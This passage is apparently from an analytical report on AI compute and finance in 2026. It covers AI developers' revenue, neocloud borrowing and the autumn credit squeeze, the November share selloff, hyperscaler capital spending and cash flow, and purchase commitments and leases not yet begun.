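OpenAI shows how large that part can be. It had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, according to figures that capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* attributes to reporting by Ed Zitron. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. In 2026, OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in, nearly as much as the $50 billion it committed to compute for the year. Cloud growth therefore partly reflects investors' willingness to fund AI developers. It is also an imprecise measure of AI demand, since Carpinelli and colleagues thought that ordinary services such as web hosting probably still made up most cloud revenue.

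Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs with revenue. Its revenue rose 47%, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Growth had been 144% the quarter before. Epoch AI's baseline assumes that developers' revenue triples every year, or grows about 32% a quarter, so Anthropic was still ahead of that pace. Over the year, its revenue grew about 12x while its spending on compute and other infrastructure grew just under 5x, so it earned about two and a half times as much revenue per dollar of that spending as before.

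Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on compute bought at short notice that cost much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. This is a sign of scarce compute rather than weak demand. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it did not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates and could not promise that it would grow at all. Companies routinely include such warnings, but growth of more than tenfold a year can't last long.

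OpenAI's results are the clearest evidence of a possible shortfall. According to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations. OpenAI had therefore expected a little over $60 billion, close to what it would have reached if revenue had tripled every year. Forlini describes a report from anonymous sources that partly blames the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

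Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting change. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue grew 77% during the third quarter. If so, its revenue still grew faster over the five months to November than it would need to in order to triple every year. Companies also calculate annualized revenue by scaling up revenue from a short period, sometimes a single day, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its method. The drop from $68 billion to $50 billion that alarmed investors in October came from a change in counting rather than lost sales, because the earlier figure had included partners' gross revenue.

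Some of the business OpenAI loses goes to its rivals. Forlini reports that Google's new Neon model is taking market share, and Anthropic has won many business customers. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic still needs compute. The world's stock of AI compute therefore depends more on the combined revenue of all developers than on how any one company does, unless the company losing business is the one that has promised to pay for the most data centers.

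At recent rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together sell about $120 billion of AI services a year. If that figure doubled every year, their sales from 2027 to 2030 would total about $2.6 trillion. If it tripled every year, they would total about $8.7 trillion, roughly what Gartner says data center owners need, although only part of it would reach them. The two companies would then be selling nearly $10 trillion a year by the end of 2030, about 8% of today's world output. Other sellers would also bring in revenue, so the growth actually required is less extreme. Even so, the calculation supports Wu's point that the industry could double every year for four years, which would be an extraordinary success, and still not repay the cost of what companies had built.

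### Cheaper models and total use

A shortfall could also come from AI becoming cheaper. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let a business avoid paying a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Task routing sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Both reduce spending per task, and if the price of a task halves, revenue rises only if customers run more than twice as many tasks.

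MacCarthy and Klaus see signs that companies are economizing. They write that businesses are switching from the most capable models to open-weight ones and adopting task routing, and that Goldman Sachs has barred non-engineers from using advanced AI tools. In May, Gartner (2026) found that most organizations preferred small efficiency projects to disruptive change and that their technology chiefs struggled to prove AI paid off. But Gartner also expected companies to start spending much more in 2026, so it interpreted this caution as a sign of untapped demand.

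MacCarthy and Klaus also note that Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, had leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. They take this as evidence that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. But this is a share of a fast-growing total, so if Anthropic's revenue grows 47% in a quarter and Fable 5 keeps its share, spending on Fable 5 also grows 47%.

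Anthropic's accounts give a more direct measure of pressure on prices. According to Nolan, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by about $5.4 billion, so lower prices offset roughly a tenth of the revenue that growing usage would have added.

Amazon's Bedrock service, which gives businesses access to models from many developers, is an example of use growing faster than prices fall. Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, while Fortune 500 companies' spending on it grew nearly sevenfold, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call. Spending per token would have fallen by about 60% if both figures covered the same customers, but the token figure covers all customers, not just the Fortune 500. It is also unclear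 how much of the extra use came from lower prices, because the models became more capable during the same year.

Open-weight models threaten developers more than they threaten cloud companies, because a business that switches to one still has to run it, often on rented chips. Jassy expects six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years, with most companies using several. That would help a cloud company that hosts them all but hurt developers, who would have to compete on price. Developers use their income to pay for training as well as for serving customers, so cheap rivals could reduce demand for training compute even while total AI use keeps growing.

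More efficient models also raise the amount of use needed to keep chips busy. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, partly because of efficiency gains, so demand for AI output has to grow much faster than the stock of compute to prevent idle capacity. Demand was growing that fast in autumn 2026, as the rising prices of old chips show. If growth in use slowed to 2x or 3x a year while efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the shortage could turn into a surplus even if no customer used less AI.

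### From weak revenue to fewer chip orders

Weak revenue would take time to reduce chip orders. OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $12 billion below its target, a shortfall equal to only about 1% of the world's yearly spending on AI infrastructure. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover almost three years of losses at the 2026 rate. OpenAI can therefore miss its sales targets for a while and still pay its suppliers, as its long-term contracts require.

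If a developer did rent less, the shortage of compute would delay the effect further, because a cloud company with a waiting list can rent the same chips to someone else. CoreWeave's chief executive reportedly told the television host Jim Cramer that requests for 2027 were ten times what the company could supply. Such figures probably overstate real demand, because a customer short of chips may ask several suppliers for the same capacity. Once one supplier delivers, the customer could drop the other requests, so the waiting list could shrink much faster than it grew.

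Construction adds another delay. A company that began a large data center in 2026 will need chips for it around 2028, and leaving the building empty would waste what it has already spent. Disappointing sales at the end of 2026 might therefore not reduce chip purchases until 2028, unless lenders or shareholders force an earlier cut. In the meantime, spending figures can mislead, because spending can stay high after demand has weakened or fall because supply is short. Microsoft's capital expenditure in the third quarter was lower than analysts had predicted, and Chittum reports that the company blamed late deliveries of outside capacity.

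Competition could delay a cut even longer. MacCarthy and Klaus describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose a developer spends $100 on compute and earns an extra $130, of which $60 comes from customers who leave a rival. The developer makes $30, but the industry loses $30 because only $70 of the revenue is new. The rival has the same incentive, so both keep spending. A correct forecast of industry-wide losses, such as Gartner's, would not change either company's decision.

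Executives describe their own choices in similar terms. Jassy told investors that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and that Amazon had to invest to keep its lead. Each company may also believe it will be among the winners, and some must be wrong. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026) quotes Gartner's Will Sommer: "All of them want to be the full-stack. They can't all be." A full-stack company supplies everything from the data center to the finished product.

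MacCarthy and Klaus expect the race to ease as local opposition slows the building of data centers. Compute would become more expensive, so each improvement in a model would cost more, and developers would put less of their compute into training. But Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in its third quarter even though it was scarce and costly, which is evidence against this. Scarcity may intensify the race if developers rush to secure capacity before their rivals do.

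The more other income a company has, the longer it can keep building at a poor return. Wu thinks the largest technology companies would make less money if AI disappointed but would not be in financial distress, while developers and neoclouds depend entirely on AI's growth. Gartner likewise thinks hyperscalers could sustain their AI investments for years.

Growth in that other income has slowed, though. Google's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, below the 15% analysts had expected, and some investors fear that AI is drawing people away from search. Growth in Amazon's sales outside the cloud also slowed, and over the past year the company's operations and investments used $42.4 billion more cash than they brought in.

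## What happens if credit tightens or share prices collapse

A bubble bursting can mean that lenders stop financing an industry or that its share prices crash, and the two affect the compute stock differently. A neocloud that can't borrow can't pay for its next order of chips, so tight credit can reduce purchases within months even if customers still want the capacity. A fall in share prices affects purchases only indirectly, by reducing what a company can raise from selling new shares and through pressure from shareholders. When shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 12% on one day in October 2026, the company lost no cash and could still afford as many chips as the day before.

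Both events happened in autumn 2026, and credit tightened first.

### How neoclouds borrow against chips and contracts

Lenders to neoclouds base their decisions on the chips and the rent those chips will earn. SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia’s Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big to* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. Investors put debt and equity into a separate company, which buys the chips, secures a site and power, and rents the capacity to a customer under a long contract. The rent has to cover electricity, cooling, maintenance and loan payments, and leave a profit for the owners. Before lending, a bank checks who must pay the rent, for how long, whether they must pay for capacity they don't use, and whether they can cancel or renegotiate. It also estimates the chips' residual value, which is what they could still earn after the first contract ends.

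CoreWeave says that a typical five-year contract brings in enough to repay the debt on the hardware. But it buys new hardware much faster than its old contracts bring in money. In the second quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $2.6 billion, spent $9.4 billion on capital expenditure and paid $640 million in interest, about a quarter of its revenue. It raised roughly $18 billion that quarter to keep expanding. Nebius, another neocloud, relies more on its customers, who pay 50% to 60% of the equipment cost in advance on its recent large contracts. Neither company has yet shown that it can replace its chips from its own earnings.

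Long building leases add a second risk. CoreWeave leases data centers for 15 years or more but rents out the capacity for shorter terms, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on reporting by several newspapers. If customers leave when their contracts end, CoreWeave must still pay rent.

Lenders can tighten credit by charging higher interest or by lending less against each chip, and lending less can do more damage. A neocloud that borrows $100 for hardware and repays it in five equal yearly payments would pay about $25 a year at 8% interest and about $32 at 18%, which is 28% more. The rents CoreWeave charges for older chips had recently risen by more than that, so a new contract at current prices could cover the extra interest, but one signed a year earlier at a fixed price could not.

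Suppose lenders cover 80% of the price of new hardware. A neocloud with $1 billion of its own money can then buy $5 billion worth. If lenders will cover only 60%, the same $1 billion buys $2.5 billion worth. A fairly modest change in loan terms has halved the amount of hardware the neocloud can buy, even though demand has not changed.

### Nvidia's attempt to keep credit flowing

Nvidia depends on its customers' ability to borrow. In August 2026 it signed memorandums with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up financing platforms that would raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. The partners had yet to complete final agreements or commit the money. Nvidia has the option to cover up to a quarter of the total, or $125 billion, if lenders consider a project too risky. SiliconANGLE interprets this offer as a sign that lenders don't yet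 trust the residual value of chips without extra support.

Chip makers support their customers in other ways too. Nvidia invested $2 billion in CoreWeave earlier in 2026. It also owns shares in AI companies such as Anthropic and lends to them while they buy its chips, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips, can guarantee customers' loans. Telecom equipment makers similarly lent to their customers during the 1990s.

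This kind of support is least reliable in a slump, because Nvidia's sales would fall just as neoclouds ran short of money. In *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026), Martina Raveni of the research firm GlobalData warns that weaker AI demand could hurt neoclouds and their suppliers, customers and lenders all at once.

SiliconANGLE's analysts used their own judgment, not a model, to estimate how the Nvidia partnerships would change the odds of a broad break in the AI boom.

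| Year the break begins | Original estimate | If the partnerships go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 5% |
| 2028 | 25% | 20% |
| 2029 | 35% | 30% |
| 2030 | 20% | 30% |

They reasoned that easier credit would delay a downturn but make it more severe, because companies would build more before finding out whether customers could pay for it. They also repeated technology analyst Ben Thompson's warning that lenders can pull back while every chip is still in use, and within two months lenders had done so.

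### The credit squeeze

In mid-September 2026, the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in more than three years. Lending to AI projects had already slowed. Parekh reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June and only $23 billion in September, a drop of 80%. The rate rise came too late to explain more than part of that drop, although lenders may have expected it. A few very large deals can also dominate a single month, which makes any comparison of two months unreliable.

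Stronger evidence came from the bond market in October, when Gartner warned of a revenue gap and Barclays downgraded three makers of data center equipment, arguing that businesses were spending just 5% of their technology budgets on AI. Kobie (2026), in *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*, reports that Oracle's shares fell 9% and CoreWeave's 15% as alarm spread. One of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which give investors no claim on particular chips, fell so far that its yield rose above 15%. The yield is what a buyer would earn if CoreWeave paid everything it owed, so a high yield means that investors doubt it will. Bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would fail to meet its obligations. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market's moves irrational.

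By early December, some CoreWeave bonds yielded around 18%, compared with about 5% for similar US government debt (Prior, 2026, *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%*). These yields don't raise the interest on CoreWeave's existing bonds, but they indicate what new unsecured debt would cost. CoreWeave sold $3 billion of stock instead. The buyer was the trading firm Jane Street, according to the Chinese financial news report *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (中财网, 2026). At CoreWeave's second-quarter spending rate, $3 billion lasts about a month.

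Other builders were further from having the money they needed. Parekh gives three examples:

- SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, needs $174 billion to deliver what it has promised its customers. It has not finished a single data center and has put its plan to sell shares to the public on hold.
- Nebius had raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it needs for 5 GW of planned capacity.
- Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and planned nearly 500,000.

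Most of this announced capacity depended on loans that no lender had yet agreed to make, so it was not certain to be built. The squeeze may therefore have stopped some projects that would have failed to find money anyway.

Lenders had become much choosier, but stronger companies could still borrow. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, reports that in one week of late October, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds. Together, the two deals were nearly three times September's total for AI debt, although the September figure may not count debt in the same way.

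### How much building the squeeze may prevent

In December 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service for investors, cut its forecast of neocloud capital expenditure from 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to about $755 billion. Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by only 2%, according to *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. The $515 billion cut to the neocloud forecast is slightly more than Nvidia's partnerships hoped to raise.

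The analysts blamed expensive financing, slow permits and construction delays, and Prior says they did not point to weaker demand. It is hard to tell how much of the cut comes from credit alone, because cheaper loans would not have helped a project that had no permit or grid connection. By one count that Parekh cites, at least 47 large data center projects had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked during 2026, and the research firm Bernstein thought only about 35% of the planned US pipeline was credible.

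A cut of $515 billion would have a fairly small effect on the world's compute stock. It is about 9% of the roughly $6 trillion that Gartner expects to be spent on AI infrastructure over the same four years. The stock might lose even less than that, because if chip supply is the limit, hyperscalers can buy the chips that neoclouds no longer order, and a developer who can't rent from CoreWeave can try Amazon. Investors seemed to expect a similar shift on December 7, when shares in Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose while shares in CoreWeave, Oracle and two smaller neoclouds fell.

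Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast of overall growth matters more. The firm expects combined capital spending by neoclouds and hyperscalers to grow about 40% in 2027 but only 7% to 9% in 2028. If chip spending followed that path, the stock in the earlier worked example would rise from 100 at the end of 2026 to about 370 at the end of 2028. It would reach 484 if the 2.2x trend continued and 283 if spending stayed flat. The stock would be about a quarter below the trend within two years, even though spending rose in both years.

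The research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI chips more deeply in November, by 28% for 2028, to $758 billion, and by 40% for 2030, to $923 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). Under the new forecast, spending grows about 10% a year from 2028 to 2030, compared with about 21% under the old one.

SemiAnalysis's two main reasons were that AI developers were adding new revenue more slowly and that financing had become scarcer, especially for projects without a hyperscaler behind them. Bloomberg Intelligence put less weight on revenue, but the two reasons are hard to separate because neoclouds borrow against their contracts with developers such as OpenAI. If a developer's revenue falls short of expectations, lenders have reason to doubt those contracts long before it misses a payment, so a small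 shortfall in demand could cause a large reduction in credit.

The cuts also varied widely among chip suppliers. SemiAnalysis lowered its estimate of Nvidia's computing revenue by 22% for 2027 and by 66% for 2030, because Nvidia sells more to small neoclouds than its rivals do. It left its forecast for Amazon's in-house Trainium chip unchanged for 2027 and 2028. It reduced Broadcom's expected revenue from custom chips by 11% but kept the number of chips the same, since cheaper memory would lower their prices. That last cut would not reduce the world's stock of compute, so forecast spending can fall by a larger share than compute does.

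### What a bubble is and how to test for one

Economists call a price a bubble when it is well above what an asset's future income can justify and buyers pay it because they expect to sell for even more. The difficulty is that nobody knows the future income. A simple valuation model shows how much depends on guesses about it:

*share price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate)*

A share that will pay out $3 next year is worth $100 if investors require a 9% return and expect payouts to grow 6% a year forever. If they instead require 10% and expect 5% growth, it is worth $60. Changing each assumption by one percentage point cuts the price by 40%, although the company is still growing. Slightly different inputs can therefore determine whether an analyst finds a bubble. For the same reason, a share price can halve without anyone expecting the company to sell less than it does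 today.

Statistical tests are meant to avoid these guesses. The econometrician Peter Phillips and colleagues developed the best-known approach, which looks for periods when prices grow at an accelerating rate that dividends or profits don't match. It classifies the 1990s rise of the Nasdaq, an American stock index with many technology companies, as explosive. AI companies are a harder case because some of their revenue has grown explosively too, with Anthropic's up about twelvefold in a year. A test based on past prices also can't show whether profits will eventually catch up.

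For forecasting compute, it is more useful to ask whether the business itself is weakening. SiliconANGLE suggests watching for rental prices falling, customers making less productive use of chips, and lenders tightening their terms, all at the same time. In autumn 2026, only the third had clearly happened. Rents for older chips were still rising, and neoclouds said they had little capacity left to sell. Elon Musk claimed that prices were rising for large clusters of chips but falling for small ones, which could be an early sign of weakness. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip designer Cerebras, disputed Musk's claim and said prices were going up across the market.

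Feldman sells AI hardware and has a reason to be upbeat. Scarcity may also make residual values look higher than they will turn out to be. CoreWeave has a contract renting out A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, until 2029, but it signed when there were customers for almost any working chip.

### The share price fall of November 2026

The Nasdaq reached a record on October 6, 2026, up 18.7% for the year, then lost all of that gain over the next six weeks. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, gives the losses up to November 20.

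| | Change from October 6 to November 20 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −47.5% |
| Nasdaq | −17.9% |
| S&P 500 | −11.6% |

Several worries built up during those weeks. Investors questioned whether AI would earn enough to justify its cost, and higher interest rates made AI investments more expensive to finance. In the midterm elections, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and promised to regulate AI more strictly and slow data center construction. They also won the governorship of Texas, a major site of that construction. Then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned.

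Many investors hoped that Anthropic's stock market debut, the largest ever, would restore confidence. The shares closed 17% above their offer price of $83 on November 19, but lost more than 8% the next day. Nvidia fell 14% after reports that US regulators were investigating its accounting, and the Nasdaq fell 5.3%. IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100, which tracks the largest companies on the exchange, had its worst week since March 2020. The VIX, which measures how much volatility investors expect, doubled in a week to 38.5, according to KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year*.

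Professional investors disagreed about how serious this was. David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management compared it to a mild cold that would pass in a week or two. Hank Smith of Haverford Trust told NPR that AI could stay out of favor through the next year, though he noted that profitable companies were behind the AI boom, unlike many of the firms that collapsed after 2000.

The argument remained unsettled over the following weeks. Shares recovered in the last week of November, and Huang returned to lead Nvidia, but Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 were still on course for their worst November since 2008. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) describes the recovery continuing on December 1. It ended three days later, when news that OpenAI was behind its revenue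 targets helped push Nvidia down about 8% and CoreWeave about 12% during trading. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) put the yield on ten-year US government bonds at 5.01% that day. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again the following week, which would make borrowing even harder.

Nvidia's share price is a poor guide to chip demand in this period because so much of the news about Nvidia concerned its management and accounts. Its shares had already lost about a third of their value by the start of the week in which it raised its revenue forecast for 2027, and they fell 14% in a single day that week. The higher forecast is useful evidence of demand, since Nvidia sees its customers' orders before anyone else does. That evidence is weaker because Nvidia later disclosed that its quarterly financial report would be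 late and that a board investigation had found problems with its financial controls.

The fall most directly hurt companies that needed to sell shares. CoreWeave closed at $39.46 on November 20, below its March 2025 IPO price of $40. At that price, a company must issue 76 million new shares to raise $3 billion, twice as many as at $79, leaving existing owners with a smaller share of the business. Anthropic was luckier because it sold shares before the fall, and a company keeps the money it raises even if the price later drops.

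Two more neoclouds, Lambda and Nscale, were preparing to go public. GlobalData expects successful offerings to make funding easier for all neoclouds and failed ones to lead to more mergers. A merger leaves the existing chips running, but the combined company might order fewer new ones.

### What the hyperscalers did

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This was a record, 22% more than in the previous quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies made most of these purchases while AI debt issuance was shrinking. At the end of October, after CoreWeave's bonds had fallen, they left their spending plans for the year almost unchanged.

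| 2026 guidance, in billions of dollars | Given in January | Given in July | Given in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| All four | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft lowered its figure because of late deliveries. For 2027, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" and Google expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend about $1 trillion together in 2027, 37% more than in 2026. That is close to Bloomberg Intelligence's 40% but well below the 57% a year that the 2.2x trend requires.

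The October guidance came before the worst of the share fall, so it can't show how the companies responded to November's losses. Bloomberg Intelligence made its small cuts for Microsoft and Amazon afterwards, and attributed them partly to tighter controls on data centers after the elections. Around the same time, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo said that growth in hyperscalers' AI spending may have peaked. Growth could slow even if spending keeps setting records, since growth of 84% a year is very hard to repeat.

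Cash is a bigger constraint. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, was $62 billion over the past year, down 70% from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google's $9.1 billion shortfall was mainly due to its purchases of chips and buildings, though a European fine and stocking up on chips for sale also contributed.

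These figures allow an estimate of how long the four could keep building without outside money. Fitzgerald's numbers imply capital expenditure of about $640 billion over the past year. Adding the remaining $62 billion of free cash flow gives operating cash flow of roughly $700 billion. This is probably a little high, because the spending figures include some leases that free cash flow excludes. The table compares this estimate of operating cash flow with three levels of spending in 2027.

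| Spending in 2027 | Outside money needed if operating cash flow stays at $700 billion | If it grows 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $730 billion, as in 2026 | $30 billion | None |
| $840 billion, the third-quarter pace for a full year | $140 billion | None |
| $1 trillion | $300 billion | $160 billion |

The companies could therefore sustain roughly their 2026 spending indefinitely, at least if they cut dividends and share buybacks. Cash from operations alone can't cover the increases they have promised, and some are already raising money elsewhere. Besides Microsoft's bond sale, Meta announced in October that it planned to raise $95 billion by selling shares.

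Lenders could probably supply what the four hyperscalers need. At 6% interest, borrowing $300 billion would cost $18 billion a year, less than 3% of the companies' operating cash flow. If they borrowed that much every year from 2027 to 2030, annual interest would reach about $72 billion by 2030, which would be uncomfortable but affordable. The supply of credit would matter more if AI debt issuance stayed at its September 2026 level of $23 billion a month, or $276 billion a year. The four hyperscalers could use all of that, leaving nothing for neoclouds.

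Shareholders could stop the spending increases sooner than lenders would. Alphabet's shares fell 12%, their worst day on record, after the company reported that its cash flow had become more negative. Amazon's Andy Jassy answered such worries by telling investors, "We can fund this plan." If shareholders forced hyperscalers to spend only the cash their operations bring in, and that amount stopped growing, chip spending would stay roughly flat. In the worked example, flat spending leaves the 2030 stock at a little over a quarter of its trend level.

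Spending would probably be cut outright only if operating cash flow fell, which a market crash could cause. AI investment contributed to strong US growth in the third quarter, first officially estimated at 3.4% a year and later shown to be much faster. Shares in AI companies also make up a large part of many Americans' retirement savings. If falling shares and canceled projects led to a recession, businesses would buy less advertising, which pays for much of what Google and Meta build. The US job market was already weakening. In November, employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000.

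A moderate squeeze on financing could, however, make later borrowing cheaper. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, argues that heavy AI spending keeps inflation high by driving up the price of chips and other equipment, and that a slower buildout would relieve some of the pressure on long-term interest rates. The market strategist Ed Yardeni calls the current limits on money, power and permits healthy because they make overinvestment less likely. He expects hyperscalers to keep their access to financing.

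Even that optimistic view is compatible with much slower growth in compute. Ma reports a projection that the four companies and Oracle will invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030, a rise of about a quarter followed by three years of level spending. If the world's other chip buyers followed the same pattern, the stock in the worked example would reach about 780 in 2030, a third of the trend level.

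## How much future compute is already under contract

Companies have signed contracts for trillions of dollars of future AI spending, but those contracts probably cover only about a tenth of the compute the world would add in 2030 if spending grows as Gartner expects. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations at the end of September 2026. In early November, Anthropic disclosed $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute, and raised the figure to $901 billion eight days later. These totals overstate the compute under contract through 2030 because much of the money will pay for buildings, electricity and services, or is due after 2030, and two or more companies often report the same deal.

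### From running chips to announced plans

Future compute is more certain the closer it is to operating in a data center. The table lists chips already in use first and non-binding plans last.

| Stage | Latest figures |
|---|---|
| Chips running | Roughly 33 to 44 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 |
| Chips delivered but not running | Roughly 11 to 22 million H100-equivalents |
| Sites and equipment under construction | Alphabet $145 billion; two Meta sites expected to cost $41 billion |
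| Purchase commitments | Alphabet $924 billion; Meta $455 billion; Amazon $160 billion, plus $95 billion for energy, content and software |
| Signed leases that have not begun | $1,304 billion at Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle |
| Rental contracts, many of them take-or-pay | Anthropic owes $901 billion, including some leases; Oracle is owed $664 billion, Alphabet $568 billion and CoreWeave $133 billion |
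| Announced plans with no binding contract | No reliable total |

The first two rows are estimates. Epoch AI's figures imply that 60% to 80% of the chips delivered by the end of 2025 were in operation. The table applies the same shares to the 55 million H100-equivalents that suppliers will have delivered by the end of 2026.

Some delivered chips are waiting for electricity. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) describes Amazon emails from August, first reported by Business Insider, about a process for accepting server racks before their final sites are ready. Amazon expected to hold about $5 billion of Nvidia racks this way and to receive about $3 billion more each month. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt, $5 billion of racks would fill about 0.17 GW. The monthly deliveries equal nearly a fifth of AWS's capital expenditure at the time. Amazon said that keeping hardware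 near its sites is routine, but it did not disclose how long the racks wait, so it is unclear from the emails whether the amount in storage is growing.

The wait could get longer, because Morgan Stanley estimates that US data centers will have 32 GW less power than they need through 2028, a shortfall of about 34%. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in August that customers were securing land, power and building shells two to three years ahead. If so, most sites for the chips of 2027 and 2028 already have owners or tenants, but many sites for 2030 do not.

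Alphabet's accounts provide the best measure of work in progress. At the end of September, the company had $145 billion of assets still in construction or assembly, more than its capital expenditure in the first nine months of the year. These assets include servers and buildings. Meta has moved some of its construction into separate companies. It owns 20% of two data center projects in Texas and Louisiana and will rent the finished buildings starting in 2028 and 2029.

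### What the large buyers have ordered

A purchase commitment stays off the buyer's balance sheet until the supplier delivers, so investors have to look for it in the notes to the accounts. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares the notes for September 2026 and finds that each company counts these commitments differently.

Alphabet's $924 billion consists of $802 billion under contracts with more than a year left and $122 billion that is mostly open purchase orders. Its long-term supply agreements reserve factory capacity and components through 2032, and it expects to make most of those payments by 2031. The total also includes content licenses and electricity contracts, some of which last until 2054. Where a contract lets the price or volume vary, Alphabet counts the maximum, so it could pay less than $924 billion without breaking any contract.

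Some of the components will go into systems that Google sells to other companies. Those chips will add to the world's compute stock but not to Google's.

Meta's $455 billion figure covers only contracts it can't cancel, with variable payments counted at their minimum. The money will go to other companies' cloud services, servers and network equipment, energy, and consumer hardware such as headsets. Meta does not publish the split. It may also have to buy up to $14.7 billion more cloud capacity over five years, unless the provider sells that capacity to someone else. Including leases, Meta's commitments total about $825 billion, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元 主要投向AI算力与基础设施* (2026), a Chinese news report.

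These totals have grown quickly. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) note lists, as of the end of March, $238 billion of contracts and $183 billion of leases that had not begun. The company then nearly doubled the combined total in six months by adding $390 billion, almost three times its capital expenditure for 2026.

Amazon reports a much smaller total because it leaves out ordinary open orders that it can generally cancel. It has committed $160 billion to property and equipment and another $95 billion to energy, digital content and software. The $160 billion covers warehouses as well as data centers, so even that is not all for AI.

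Microsoft doesn't publish a total for its purchase commitments, although it warns investors that it may have to sign long-term contracts to get scarce supplies. This is a large gap in the record, since Microsoft's capital expenditure was $45 billion in the September quarter, according to Sterling, and about three-quarters of that went to short-lived equipment such as processors.

Nvidia has to order from factories before it receives its customers' orders. 赵颖 (2026) reports in *AI资本局* that Morgan Stanley found Nvidia's inventory and related purchase commitments had reached about 32% of expected annual revenue by January 2026, up from a usual 15% to 20%. If Nvidia's production costs are about a quarter of its revenue, as Epoch AI's margin estimate implies, the inventory and commitments were enough to supply roughly 15 months of sales. This figure is almost a year old, so Nvidia's current commitments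 may be very different.

Alphabet's purchase commitments may be so large partly because it designs its own chips and has to reserve much of the manufacturing capacity for them. A cloud company that buys from Nvidia can leave that to Nvidia. Comparing the two companies' commitments is therefore a poor way to judge which plans to install more compute.

### Leases on unfinished buildings

*Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) reports that five companies have signed $1,304 billion of leases that have not begun. A data center lease begins when the landlord hands over a usable building, so no regular rent is due while the building is unfinished or has no power. Until then, the company reports the total future payments in a note to its accounts.

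| Company | Leases not yet begun | When they begin |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $356 billion | Late 2026 to 2036 |
| Microsoft | $329 billion in the August count | Fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2034 |
| Oracle | $260 billion in the August count | Fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2029 |
| Amazon | $165 billion | Not given |
| Alphabet | $131 billion | 2026 to 2031 |

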